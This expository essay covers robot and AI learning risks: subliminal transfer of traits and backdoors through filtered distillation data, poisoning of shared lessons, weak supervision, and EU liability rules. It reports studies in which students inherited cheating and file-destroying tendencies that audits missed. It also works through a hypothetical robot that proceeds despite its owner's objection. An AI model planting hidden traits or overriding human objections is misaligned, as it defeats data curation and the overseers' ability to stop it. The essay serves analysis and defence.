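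Some lessons are harmful only because robots share them. A parent may reasonably let a careful fourteen-year-old use the bread knife and tell the robot so. If the robot shares this as "children may have the bread knife", that parent's decision is extended to children in 9,999 other families. A reviewer who watched the original lesson would find nothing wrong with it. Sharing also makes poisoning more attractive, since a hostile visitor who fools one robot affects all of them.

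### Machines as teachers

Developers often train one model on another's outputs, a practice called distillation, because it is cheaper than collecting human examples. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that distillation can pass on traits that nobody can find in the training data, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

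1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love an animal, such as cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. Software discards any answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. A student model, which never sees the instruction about cats, trains on the remaining sequences.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

A student model can pick up its teacher's traits, including malicious ones, by training on numbers the teacher produced. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that students of a misaligned teacher gave more unethical and dangerous answers, even though Cloud's team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A policy researcher quoted in the article suspected that some meaningful references had slipped through. Cloud replied that even the model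 that produced the numbers couldn't identify which ones carried a trait.

The usual explanation is geometric. A network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, define a point in a space with billions of dimensions. Call the shared starting model $\theta_0$, the teacher $\theta_T$ and the change that training makes to the student $\delta$. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, show that the student's squared distance from the teacher changes by

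$$\|\delta\|^2 - 2\,\delta^{\top}(\theta_T - \theta_0)$$

Suppose the teacher is 10 units from the starting model, and training on numbers moves the student 1 unit, with 0.1 of that in the teacher's direction. The squared distance between student and teacher changes by $1 - 2 \times 0.1 \times 10 = -1$, so the student is now slightly closer to the teacher. It may then resemble the teacher in ways unrelated to numbers.

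This also suggests why the effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a student's preference exceeded that of every control student in 97 percent of runs when teacher and student started out identical, but in 19 percent when they differed in their initial parameters and the order of their original training data. In the runs where it did, the typical gain was 35.3 percentage points for identical models and 0.8 for the others.

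Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's parameters instead of only a small add-on (LoRA), and that it usually weakened or vanished when the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when they trained all parameters, though their model had only 160 million. The effect therefore doesn't require the add-on, but a developer who changes the training setup may see a strong effect or none.

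Later experiments passed on more complicated traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred a backdoor and a tendency to cheat at chess, though both were always weaker in the student than in the teacher. Hatami and colleagues used image-processing models that counted shapes and answered with numbers. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) worked with software agents that choose actions.

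| Hidden trait | What the student trained on | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the wolf as favourite animal (Nief and colleagues) | Numbers | 50.4% | 8.9% before training |
| Answering in French if the prompt has a woman's name (Dubiński and colleagues) | Numbers | 23.5% | 0% with a man's name |
| Trying to cheat at chess (Dubiński and colleagues) | Numbers | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |
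| Choosing pictures of one animal (Hatami and colleagues) | Numbers based on a count of shapes | up to about 10 points higher | student of an unbiased teacher |
| Irreversibly destroying files or accounts (Dang and colleagues) | Harmless office tasks | 33.9% of episodes | 6.4% before training |

The last experiment is the closest to robotics. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to delete things, had it plan harmless tasks such as writing reports, and discarded every plan that mentioned deletion. A student trained on the remaining plans still became destructive. The plans' terse style could explain only part of this, because a student whose teacher had learned the same style with reversible actions destroyed something in just 11.2 percent of episodes. A second language model that audited the data removed one example in 1,200, and the effect didn't shrink. In a simpler test, the share of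 destructive first choices ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 percent across three training runs. When a task explicitly forbade destruction, the students nearly always obeyed.

If this happened in robots, curators would find nothing harmful to remove. An older robot that had learned to offer knives blade first could teach a newer one to stack plates, and the newer robot might become more inclined to offer knives blade first, even though no recording showed a knife. Nobody appears to have tested this. Robot movements could plausibly contain such a signal, because there are many equally good ways to carry a plate, just as there are many acceptable ways to continue a list of numbers. A company that builds successive robots on the same base model would also meet the main condition for the effect.

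The more immediate concern is that a student may copy its teacher's ordinary faults. *Offline Semantic Guidance for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Policy Distillation* (2026) compresses a large VLA into a small one and warns that the student may silently inherit failures such as a gripper that opens and closes for no reason. Unlike a hidden preference, this fault is visible in the demonstrations.

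Replacing demonstrations with feedback wouldn't stop a teacher from passing on hidden traits. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a model can pass a trait to another model through scores alone, by rating the other model's attempts.

Some defences examine the student instead of its data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to find and block a hidden trait without knowing in advance what it is. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues identified nearly every student's trait from the changes in its parameters. They also found that students often pick up the topic of a teacher's trait without the teacher's attitude to it. Students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39 percent of answers, about as often as students of a teacher that loved cats (42 percent)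 and far more often than the original model (8 percent). So it would be unwise to rely on hidden transfer to teach a safety lesson such as "keep knives away from children".

### Learners that outgrow their teachers

A robot can outperform its teachers without being exceptionally intelligent. Policies trained with ILEED sometimes beat the best demonstrator, and *SynthDemo-RL* cites a policy that surpassed the motion-planning software it had learned from. Scheutz describes a robot that learns to assemble a chest of drawers from a manual and finds shortcuts. It works so fast and in such an odd order that its teacher can't tell whether it has understood the task.

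This weakens the most basic safeguard, a person who objects. Suppose the robot is 99 percent sure that an action is safe. The owner objects to 90 percent of unsafe actions and, by mistake, to 20 percent of safe ones. After an objection, the chance that the action is unsafe is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.2} \approx 4.3\%$$

When the owner objects, the chance of danger is 4.3 percent. If an accident is 50 times as bad as stopping, the robot should stop, because the expected harm of carrying on is $0.043 \times 50$, or about 2.2 times the harm of stopping. As the robot's methods become stranger, the owner might object to 80 percent of safe actions. The chance of danger after an objection then falls to 1.1 percent, the expected harm falls to 0.56 times that of stopping, and the robot carries on. The owner still objects to as many dangerous actions as before, but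 the objections no longer stop the robot.

The robot's 99 percent estimate could also be wrong. If it learned from the visitor, it may be just as sure that the blade should go first. Designers can require the robot to stop at every objection, however sure it is. But then it will often stop needlessly, and its owner may be tempted to switch the rule off.

The best-known measurements of weak supervision come from language models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. They measured the share of the possible improvement that survived the poor labels:

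$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

On language tasks the student clearly outperformed its teacher, and with an improved training method it came close to GPT-3.5. It recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. That is discouraging for robotics, because judging whether a handover is considerate is more like predicting preferences than like answering questions with known answers. Calculating the gap also required the correct labels, which owners don't have once their robot has become more capable than they are.

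### Prediction and blame

Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008), in *Learning robots interacting with humans*, argue that nobody can fully predict what a robot that learns from experience will do. Examples alone never determine what to do in a new situation, so every learning method relies on background assumptions, for instance that the examples represent what the robot will meet later. These assumptions are conjectures and may be wrong. As a result, designers can't fully control what the robot does around people, and it is hard to assign responsibility for any damage it causes.

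If a robot completes 300 randomly chosen handovers without a mistake, its designers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 percent, because a robot with a higher rate would get through all 300 less than 5 percent of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$). This assumes that later handovers resemble the tested ones and that the policy stays the same. Neither assumption holds once the robot moves into a new home and keeps learning, so a thousand more factory tests wouldn't restore that confidence.

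Designers can still foresee some risks. They can predict that some visitor will teach the robot to offer a blade, even if they can't predict which one. A safety filter that limits the robot's movements also works without anyone predicting what the robot will learn, as long as learning can't change the filter.

Scheutz asks who is to blame when a robot misses something important in a lesson. If a recorded dataset lacks the information, the learning algorithm isn't at fault. When a person teaches the robot directly, the algorithm may have failed to draw an obvious inference, or the teacher may have left something out. Teachers can't easily tell which, because they don't know how much the robot already understands. He expects people to blame the machine at first, but worries that teachers may also be blamed or blame themselves. A human apprentice would have understood the owner who taught "handle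 first" and never mentioned children. It would be fairer to blame the company for selling a robot that needed to be told about children, at least if the company hadn't warned the owner.

EU law largely takes the same view. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products, including software, put on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts can presume either the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. They must consider a product's ability to keep learning after the sale when judging whether it is defective. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. It is still unclear how courts will treat a lesson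 from a malicious visitor, and the visitor's own liability depends on national law.

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, is meant to prevent such harm. As adopted, it requires manufacturers to assess the hazards they can foresee from a machine's "self-evolving behaviour", and to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. These requirements suit a factory arm better than a robot sold to learn whatever its owner teaches it. The regulation also excludes household appliances that certain other EU product laws cover, so it may not apply to a kitchen robot.

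### Why more capable robots might choose better

Greater autonomy usually comes with greater ability, and some of the failures in the kitchen result from a lack of ability. A robot that recognises a child, remembers who asked for the knife and understands why people turn it round is less likely to confuse a hand with a knife block. It can also ask better questions. Scheutz considers explicit instruction an advantage of robots that learn through conversation, because a teacher can state the norms along with the task rather than leave the robot to infer them. Connected robots could also compare homes. If people in 9,900 of 10,000 homes offered the handle, the visitor's habit would stand out, even in a house where he did most of the teaching.

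These gains are likely to be greatest in judging skill and context. They help less in judging a teacher's aims, because even a cleverer observer can't tell aims from errors by behaviour alone. They also don't settle who has the right to decide. A robot could know that most families keep knives from young children and still have to ask whether this parent does. Greater ability doesn't guarantee restraint either, since the VLAs in HazardArena got better at dangerous tasks as they got better at harmless ones. Explicit instruction also leaves the robot dependent on its instructor, who, as Scheutz acknowledges, may be uninterested in ethics or malicious.

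Greater autonomy makes a robot safer overall only if its judgement improves faster than its number of unsupervised lessons grows. If a robot learns 100 lessons a year and misjudges 1 percent of them, it picks up one bad lesson a year. A successor that misjudges only 0.1 percent but learns 10,000 lessons a year picks up ten.
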